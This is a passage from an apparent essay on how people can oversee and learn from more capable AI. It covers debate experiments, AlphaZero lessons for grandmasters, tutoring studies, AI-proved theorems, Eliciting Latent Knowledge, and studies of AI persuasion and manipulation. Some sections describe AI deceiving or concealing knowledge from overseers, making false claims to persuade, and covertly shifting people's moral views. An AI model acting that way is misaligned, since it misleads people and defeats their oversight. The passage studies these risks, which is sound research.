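| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 91.3% with hybridization and quotations | No private information, since people could search the web |
| Carro and colleagues | About 50% | 57.6% with debate | Knowledge of obscure topics |
| Rahman and colleagues | 49% | 70.1% with debate | Reference documents |
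| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 75% | 73% with arguments for both answers | Specialist knowledge |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 75% | 73% with research questions | Specialist knowledge, though people could search the web |

Only Jain and colleagues beat the accuracy of an AI that was usually right, and they did it by leaving most of the work to the AI. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public experiment in which an oversight method had made human judges more accurate than letting them consult a modern frontier model that was free to choose its answer. Carro and colleagues' later experiment did not test this either, because they also told the consultant which side to argue.

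Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On the factual questions, participants who sent the AI more than one message were less likely to get the answer right. Perhaps people succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. This resembles hybridization but relies on people's confidence instead of the AI's. It works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, which is true of fewer and fewer subjects.

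### What does the judge not already know?

Debate can help by giving judges facts they lack. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference documents, so the judges learned about evidence they would otherwise have missed. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no such documents, but the models could still inform judges because a model knows far more about, say, quantum computers than most people do.

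The results were much less consistent when Carro and colleagues replaced the people with AI judges, which probably knew many of the facts already. After reading the debates, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 became more accurate, rising from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other leading models changed little. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

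Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion made three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate when they had to reach agreement, but it made panels of seven that mixed models and personas more accurate. The researchers had told some of these judges to start with false beliefs, and those judges may have been following that instruction instead of weighing the arguments.

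Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies missing information, and less well when it has to overturn an existing belief. They also think the debaters may need to be more capable than the judge, but not by too much. A judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a much weaker one can't tell which debater is right. The need for some gap fits a result they cite from Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But human judges faced perhaps the largest gap of all and still improved, so the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation.

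Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that took on human personas. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants and let the debaters see them. These debaters also had documents that the judge lacked, so the result fits the idea that missing information matters, but it doesn't explain why taking on a persona should help.

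Many disagreements about what to do arise from missing facts. If two people disagree about a minimum wage because they expect different effects on employment, a debate could supply evidence that settles part of the dispute. Debaters have less to reveal about the mere addition argument, because its premises and numbers all fit on one page. They could still raise objections the judge had never considered, such as the odd consequences of judging worlds by average welfare, but it is unknown whether that would lead to better judgements. Carro and colleagues used only questions with known answers because, if a debate changed someone's mind on a subjective question, they could not have told whether the change was for the better.

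## Can AI teach people ideas that no person had before?

In nearly all of these experiments, somebody already knew the right answer, even if the reviewers did not. An AI that reasons better than everyone may use ideas that no person has. Chess is a good way to test whether people can learn such ideas from a machine, because programs have outplayed the best humans for decades and a player who has learned something can show it by finding a better move.

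### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

AlphaZero plays chess as well as Go, and it learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for ideas that human players lacked. A journal published the final version in 2025. They worked in four steps:

1. They picked positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to be difficult.
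2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered, and searched for something inside its neural network that set the preferred line apart. They called this a concept.
3. They kept only concepts that another AI could learn. AlphaZero taught each one to an earlier version of itself through example positions, and the researchers tested this student on positions it had not seen.
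4. They dropped concepts that the network's activity during human games could account for as well as its activity during AlphaZero's own games.

The second step uses some simple mathematics. Each board position produces a list of numbers, z, inside the network. The researchers looked for another list, v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every move, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. Such a v stands for something the preferred line has more of, such as space or active pieces. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

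The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 20 in every 1,000. The filters are a sensible way to choose what to teach. But many candidates were patterns that people already knew or that applied to only one position, so the 97.6% does not mean that people could never learn most of what AlphaZero knows.

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its main calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

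| Grandmaster | First test | Test on new positions | Gain (percentage points) | Extra puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 | 1 of 16 |

The last column follows from the number of puzzles each player saw, which was 36 or 48 over the three phases, or 12 or 16 per phase. Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

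In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, provoking Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to that square. The seemingly harmless pawn move exposes the black king enough that in one variation White can give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the calculations. The same player found none of AlphaZero's four moves on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

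These results suggest that the lesson worked, but only four players took part, and the fourth improved by only one puzzle. No control group took both tests without the lesson, so the second set of puzzles may simply have been easier. The players may also have learned only that the answer is usually a surprising move, rather than any particular concept. Schut and colleagues did use a control with the AI students, and found that those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned a concept more slowly than those trained on examples of it. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions in the same way.

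The experiment counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a fair standard in chess, where AlphaZero's results show that its moves are usually better than a human's, but strictly the experiment measured whether players came to agree with the program. It may also have missed some learning, because in the second test players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

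The grandmasters were probably learning to weigh familiar considerations differently, although players called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". Strong players have long used bishops to provoke pawn weaknesses, and Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in when it applies familiar ideas. For example, it gives less weight to keeping its pieces and more to space and activity. An overseer might need to reweigh considerations in a value argument too, since people who disagree about the mere addition argument mostly recognise the same ones. Unlike a chess player, who can find out whether the new weighting wins more games, the overseer has no comparable test.

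### A tutor that keeps track of the learner

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines but could not ask why their own move was worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try out moves and see how AlphaZero responds. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes having a language model run the lesson.

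Interpretability is the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, usually by inspecting their inner workings. In agentic interpretability, the model explains itself in a conversation. It works out what the learner knows and misunderstands, and offers explanations without being asked. The learner also comes to understand the model better.

The model would teach just beyond what the learner can do alone, in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. In a hypothetical example, a language-model version of AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. It makes up a name for one of its own concepts, designs puzzles around it and explains it gradually while the player asks questions.

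Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole, and Kim and colleagues expect testing to be difficult. The learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one. And if the knowledge is superhuman, the experimenters may not be able to tell whether the learner has understood it.

The method also depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could teach well while concealing some information, so the paper recommends direct inspection for high-stakes safety work. It also suggests combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its inner workings, then checking whether its explanations match the changes. Without such a check, the method is least useful when overseers don't yet know whether to trust an AI, which is when they need it most.

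### When AI help leaves people less able

The AlphaZero players attempted every puzzle before they saw the answer. Randomised studies of more ordinary learning suggest that attempting a problem first matters a great deal.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tutor on 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in a class built around group exercises. The researchers had told the tutor to go one step at a time and not give away the answer.

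Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Some had an ordinary chatbot, some had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some had no AI. All of them later took an exam without AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without the assistant.

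| Help from AI | Result while using it | Result afterwards, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics tutor that held back the answer | Median study time of 49 minutes, against a 60-minute class | Median score of 4.5, against 3.5 after the class and 2.75 before either |
| Ordinary chatbot for mathematics | Practice grades 48% higher than with no AI | Exam grades 17% lower |
| Mathematics tutor that gave hints | Practice grades 127% higher | About the same as with no AI |
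| Coding assistant | About two minutes faster, which could be chance | 50% on the quiz, against 67% |

The students with the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less. Of the three mathematics groups, the one with no AI had the lowest practice grades but did at least as well as the others on the exam.

So people still learned when the AI left the hard step to them. The coding study had similar results. Programmers who asked the assistant about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it do the writing or debugging averaged below 40%. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or able to begin with.

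The evidence that a tutor improves on ordinary study is weaker than the evidence that easy answers do harm. The mathematics tutor only avoided that harm. The physics tutor produced a clear gain, but the students took the test soon after the lesson, so the result is weak evidence of what they remembered a month later.

Using either tutor as a model for teaching new ideas has a further problem. In both studies, the instructions to the AI included correct solutions that teachers had prepared, and nobody could prepare such solutions for an idea that no person has. The AlphaZero study instead used AlphaZero's own moves as the answer key, which is reasonable only for an AI whose answers have proved reliable.

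### How experts absorbed the proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematicians have been learning from AI on a much larger scale since the autumn of 2026, when AI systems began proving famous conjectures faster than people could read the proofs. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The check confirms that a theorem is true, but people still have to work out why it is true.

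By September, researchers were using the proof checker Lean to stake a claim to a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

One of the largest results was VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on 23 November. It concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large grids, a computer can find the determinant quickly using only additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n grid needs at least

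2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

such operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. That eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote about the proofs the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He said the Lean versions certify them well beyond what a journal would normally demand, but he introduced his account of how the proofs work with "From what little I understand so far".

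Fortnow understood the rough outline of Anthropic's proof on the same day. *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the proof as splitting the problem into two cases and settling one of them by diagonalisation, which means building something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Fortnow had published a survey of that technique in 2000, so his quick grasp of the outline is what one would expect if people absorb new ideas by connecting them to old ones. Following the whole proof is much harder. On 26 November, 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news article, that no mathematician had yet worked through all of Anthropic's argument by hand. The article also cited Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, who thought the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

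On 24 November OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns walks along the edges of a flat-faced shape in many dimensions. It says that the shortest walk from one corner to another never needs more steps than some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who led an online collaboration on the problem in 2010, heard the news by email from a colleague, Jesús De Loera. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) describes experts exchanging emails about the results and De Loera planning an online seminar to study them.

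Sophie Huiberts, who works on the same subject, had not looked at the proof when writing *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but believed it because of the Lean certificate. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that the simplex method, a standard optimisation method, runs in polynomial time if one slightly changes the problem's limits. The new result implies that the traditional version of the method does not always run in polynomial time. Huiberts could therefore conclude that the small changes provably help. So an expert can draw new conclusions from a result without following its proof, at least if they understand the surrounding subject well.

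The proofs can be very hard to read. In October OpenAI released hundreds of papers, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had a human reader who understood them. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, found the paper on it too badly written to read without AI help. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for two key properties of one construction, it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper.

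Some of the formal proofs are also far too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading them at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

Even checking every line would not be enough. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on a difficult manuscript, until every step seemed right. Fortnow's adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. Fortnow found it only years later, while writing a different proof of the same result with Sophie Laplante. Experts were also practising thin oversight of each other long before AI. Fortnow gave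 up on fully understanding several other famous proofs and trusted the people who had read them.

AI can help with this work too. Fortnow recommends asking it about a step you are stuck on, and had Claude write a clearer version of the Unique Games proof. In another case, AI supplied the main ideas for a faster way to find the cheapest network that connects a set of points. The human authors verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Simplifying an argument is a good test of understanding because it requires knowing which parts matter.

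Background knowledge helps people follow an AI's argument, but they may still need time to understand it. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved part of a result about quantum games and left a stronger version open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the AI proof of the stronger version is correct and notes that it starts where the 2016 paper stopped. Yuen still expected to need time to digest it. Yuen also thinks that specialists in other fields probably already knew the proof's tricks between them. An idea can be new to everyone working on a problem but already known to people in other fields, who may be able to teach it.

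The main threat to this process may be a lack of motivation. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Arpan Sadhukhan worries that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation, opportunity or ability to understand them. The tutoring studies give some support to this worry, since people learned less when they could get the answer without working for it.

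An overseer of value arguments would face all of this without a proof checker. Given exact statements of the four natural answers to the mere addition argument, Lean could confirm that they contradict each other, but it could not show which one to give up. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) also warns that a proof in Lean may establish a different theorem from the one its author intended. Someone who formalised "no worse than" as "at least as good as" would make this mistake, and Lean would accept the result.

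### Can teaching keep up with training?

Even an excellent tutor might fall behind. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The AI might know about the theft while the people see nothing wrong.

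In one strategy in the report, AI would help people propose theories about the vault, run experiments and interpret the results, until they understood the vault well enough to spot any trick that the AI could.

The objection starts from how developers train AI with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its predictions improve slightly. This process doesn't require the model to form theories that a person could state. The model may develop ways of thinking that predict very well but that people could learn only slowly, or not at all. An AI that used only the ideas it had taught people would then be weaker than one without this limit, and a developer who wanted the stronger system would have to accept that it used ideas its overseers had not learned.

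Some of AlphaZero's strength comes from calculating far more than a person can, and Schut and colleagues accept that no lesson can give people that ability. They hoped instead to teach the ideas AlphaZero had found through that calculation.

One reply is that the objection describes only a possible failure. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible way it fails. Teaching might still work well enough for many real systems.

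Another reply is that learning an idea can be much faster than discovering it. In the AlphaZero study, a student network needed only 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 by self-play. But the student was the same kind of network as its teacher, unlike a person, and the study does not show how much more slowly people would learn.

People also don't need to learn everything the AI knows. The guards need to know whether the diamond is there, and could ignore most of what the AI has learned about the vault. This helps if somebody can tell which parts of the AI's knowledge are relevant. If the thief's trick relies on physics the guards have never heard of, they won't know to ask about it.

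A more ambitious reply is to make training search for ideas that people can use. Christiano proposed this in *Learning the prior* (2020). Roughly, developers would search for a set of notes, z, that gives the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes. The second measures how well people who use the notes predict each known outcome yᵢ from the facts xᵢ. In chess, the notes might be a book of principles, and the search would favour a book that sounded sensible and helped its readers predict who would win from a given position. The best notes might be too long for anyone to read. People would then need AI assistants to use them, and the difficulties of amplification would return.

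The problem arises sooner with a value argument because there are no known outcomes to predict. The second term therefore disappears, and the search would return whichever notes people already found most plausible.

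## Can AI help people reason about values without steering them?

An AI might help people think through their ideas about value even if it cannot show that its own are correct. Philosophers and developers have proposed tools that question a user's moral view, lay out an argument, or help a group find a statement its members can accept. All of these tools could also push people towards a conclusion, and experiments suggest that AI advice sways people fairly easily.

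### Questions and maps

Socrates questioned people about virtues until they saw the problems in their own definitions. In 2020 the philosophers Lara and Deckers proposed an AI assistant that would do something similar. Lara later expanded the proposal into a design called SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*.

The user first says what they think is right in a particular case. The assistant then checks the facts behind that view, asks what its key words mean, looks for steps in the reasoning that don't follow, and points out personal limitations that may be distorting the user's judgement. It also asks whether the view is ethically plausible. The user makes the decision, and the assistant can advise on how to carry it out.

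Other philosophers had suggested an assistant that takes a user's ranking of values and recommends what to do. Lara and Deckers objected that such an assistant deliberates for the user, so if it stopped working, they might reason no better than before they used it. SocrAI would instead leave the hard step to the user, as the better tutors in the previous section did.

Lara and Deckers proposed a design but did not test it, so we don't know whether people would reason better after using it. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that the check for ethical plausibility seems to bring in moral content. Questions can steer people too. If an assistant always asked defenders of a critical level of welfare about tormented lives, but never asked defenders of total welfare about the Repugnant Conclusion, it would favour one side without asserting anything. An auditor could catch this by comparing the questions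 that users on each side receive.

An argument map is a diagram with claims in boxes and arrows showing which claims support or oppose others. An AI could draft one from an essay and let the reader correct it. A map of the mere addition argument would show the first three natural answers leading to a conclusion that the fourth denies, a conflict readers could miss when answering the leaf questions separately. To test readers' grasp of the argument, a researcher could remove a premise and see whether they notice. But someone still has to choose which objections to include, and the map doesn't show how much each one should count.

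### Helping a group find common ground

Researchers have tested tools for groups more thoroughly. The best known is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach mutual understanding through communication. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it worked in a 2024 study:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
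2. One language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predicted rankings.
4. Members see the top few drafts, rank them, and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members vote again.

A round takes about 15 minutes. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Group members approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority opinions more weight than that.

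These measures of approval and agreement don't show whether anyone reasoned better. For example, a group discussing the mere addition argument might unanimously approve a statement that both the number of people and the quality of their lives matter, but that statement wouldn't settle which premise to reject.

The voting rule also reflects a view about fairness. Suppose four members score statement X 9 out of 10 and the fifth scores it 1, while the first four score statement Y 6 and the fifth scores it 5. X has the higher average, 7.4 against 5.8, but Y is better for the least satisfied member. An earlier version of the system could use either standard. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, under which X wins by four votes to one. Tessler and colleagues see a separate voting rule as an advantage because people can inspect and change it.

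*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a more fundamental criticism from Volpe, that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Habermas did not hold that deliberation should aim at consensus. The criticism seems right for disputed questions of value. If two members disagree because one has seen a real flaw in the other's argument, a statement that leaves out their disagreement hides what the group most needs to discuss. Other tools show the disagreement instead. On Pol.is, people vote on one another's short statements, and software groups people who vote alike. This shows where people disagree but does little to explore why.

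Newer tools try to save participants' time. People using an AI mediator must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for them. That could let far more people take part. But someone who sends a representative may have their current opinion considered fairly without ever hearing the argument that would have changed it.

More such tools are probably coming. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of pilot projects on AI tools meant to help people coordinate and form accurate beliefs. The announcement describes the fellowship's aims and terms, so it isn't evidence that the tools work.

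### Do people respond to the reasons or just the advice?

If people change their minds because they have weighed an AI's reasons, advice with reasons should affect them differently from advice without. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this with 1,269 people in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Participants read advice that ChatGPT had written for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then considered whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw the argument for it. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

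| Adviser | Argument included? | Thought pushing was right after advice in favour | Thought so after advice against | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

In every row, the answers of at least four people in ten depended on which advice they read. Including an argument did not make people significantly more likely to follow the advice. But among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had seen an argument rated the advice as more plausible, at 4.3 out of 6 compared with 3.5.

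Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. Alternatively, a bare recommendation may have been enough to remind people of a familiar reason, such as that five deaths are worse than one. The analysis also left out anyone who later misremembered the advice or its source, which may have made the advice look more influential than it was.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice to act selfishly or altruistically. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a human with a doctorate in philosophy made no detectable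 difference, although people rated the human as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI for advice on other problems. The researchers had set the AI to give useless answers to half of them. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this AI as terrible, yet its later advice on the moral dilemma moved them about as much as the good AI's did. Goldman thought a bad track record should count for a great deal, but it had little effect on these participants.

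In the third study, all 663 people read a recommendation to act selfishly, with sensible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones (for example, that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price). People moved about 7 points towards the selfish choice when they were given no reasons, and about 7 points away from it when the reasons were absurd.

Landes and colleagues conclude that advice with sensible reasons persuaded people no more than advice without reasons, and that people defer to advice that seems good enough. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is less certain. Their averages imply that sensible reasons moved people about 10 points, compared with 7 for no reasons. That difference could be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, reports that AI advice influenced moral judgements more when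 it included reasoning.

Conversations can change moral judgements for longer than a single session. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly argued against their initial rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. On a nine-point scale, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for a stricter judgement, and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for a more lenient one. Both changes lasted at least two weeks. Average ratings barely changed for the cases discussed with the chatbot that avoided moral topics.

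The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, which could explain the change, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated both chatbots as about equally convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is arguing a case without finding them especially convincing. It would have been better to ask participants whether they noticed the chatbot trying to influence them.

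### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

The largest experiments deal with political opinions, which usually combine values with factual beliefs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

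The most persuasive of eight strategies was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model's only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. Appeals to the person's own moral values moved opinions less than the instruction to be persuasive did.

But one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Several other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

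| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o, compared with the older version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

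The last row suggests that falsehoods were a side effect and not the cause of the persuasion. A model that makes more claims is more persuasive, and it apparently gets more of them wrong as it tries to find more to say.

People don't seem to notice when a persuader makes false claims. In a later set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt the persuader had made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

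These experiments compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent at about the speed a person would write them, and compared it with debaters who had practised against it. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

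This suggests an easy safeguard for tools that discuss values with overseers. Sending short messages slowly gives people some chance to check each claim. The tools would still need other safeguards, because the slowed-down AI moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

### Testing without an answer key

Suppose two overseers talk to an AI about the Repugnant Conclusion, and both raise their agreement with it from 20 to 50 out of 100. One has realised that rejecting it would mean giving up a premise that seems obvious, while the other couldn't keep up with the AI's claims and gave in. An opinion scale doesn't show this difference.

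Some tests can help to separate these cases without assuming an answer.

| Test | Who has tried it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give similar people advice for opposite sides | Krügel and colleagues; Landes and colleagues | Open-minded people should respond to good arguments on either side |
| Remove the reasons, or replace them with bad ones | Krügel and colleagues; Landes and colleagues (who also tried bad reasons) | People may supply familiar reasons themselves |
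| Check the AI's factual claims | Hackenburg and colleagues, in both studies | True claims can still be one-sided |
| Ask again weeks or months later | Hackenburg and colleagues, in both studies; Teng and colleagues | Mistakes can last too |
| Ask people to state and answer the best objection to their new view | The experiments above relied on ratings and choices instead | The AI may have taught them the objection and the reply together |

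The first test is easy to misread because if a good argument for a conclusion moves people up 20 points and an equally good argument against it moves others down 20, they may simply be responding sensibly to what they heard. A stronger version would let everyone hear both arguments in random order. If people end up agreeing with whichever side they heard first, whoever chooses the order is steering them. The researcher would also need to establish that the arguments are equally good, perhaps by having supporters of each side approve the argument for their own.

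Unequal effects are also ambiguous. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice changed answers by 22 points on average and altruistic advice by 15. That might mean people are more willing to accept excuses for selfishness. But if most participants already leaned towards the altruistic answer, they had less room to move in that direction.

Results on how long the effects last are mixed. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 people after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A view that fades this much probably wasn't well supported by the person's other beliefs, though people also forget good arguments.

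The most useful test for overseers seems to be asking them for the best objection to their new view. Someone who has adopted a critical level of welfare should be able to explain why it can favour adding a few tormented lives over many mildly good ones. A philosopher who rejects the view could judge whether they have put the objection fairly, and one who accepts it could judge their reply. Examiners could also raise an objection that the AI never mentioned, which would make it harder for the AI to prepare people for the test and would show whether the new view survives criticism. The Habermas Machine also includes a round of criticism, but it tests the group's statement rather than the members' own opinions.

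### Deciding what counts as manipulation

All of these tests assume some idea of what improper influence is. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith argues that we don't have a good enough one. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case, and advanced AI will raise cases far outside our experience. Such an AI could predict and control people's reactions much better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers. Even an AI trying to avoid manipulation would constantly have to decide which ways of talking to people were acceptable.

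Carlsmith gives three reasons why the AI could not always ask people to decide: the situation may be too complicated for them to understand, there may be no time, or their answer may depend on how the AI puts the question.

The mere addition argument shows the third problem. Suppose an AI can predict that an overseer who starts with world A+ will accept each step and then the Repugnant Conclusion, but that the same overseer will reject the conclusion and look for a faulty premise if they start with a billion lives barely worth living. The AI has to choose a starting point. If it asks the overseer which order they prefer, it has to explain why the order matters, which reveals where the argument is going. It could show both orders and say what effect it expects each to have, which seems more honest than choosing silently, but the overseer would still read one first.

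Carlsmith thinks manipulation is more urgent than many other philosophical questions, which people could postpone or survive getting wrong. People will rely on advanced AI to help with the remaining problems, and that help is of little use if the AI is manipulating them. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to know how people would want to extend their idea of manipulation to new cases, but making it act on that knowledge is harder. One proposal is to train models on excellent examples of people applying a concept or principle to a new case as it arises, and to have the best human judges of philosophical reasoning evaluate the results.

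One reply is that AI might overtake people in most fields while remaining poor at philosophy, and that by then it could be too late to stop. Another difficulty is that an AI that is good at manipulation could influence the human judges as well.

The concept of manipulation may also be confused. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces it to an intuition that people are inherently unpredictable and that their wants come from within, without any earlier cause. On this view, manipulating someone means interfering with wants that would otherwise have been their own. But everyone's wants have causes, including parents, friends and books, so the intuition gives little guidance to an AI that can foresee the effect of every sentence.

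A critic answers that we can define wanting without denying that it has causes. A thermostat "wants" a temperature in the sense that it acts to bring the room to that temperature, whatever determined the setting. This definition preserves the idea of wanting, but it doesn't establish which ways of changing what a person wants are acceptable.

### Can people be talked out of a bad idea?

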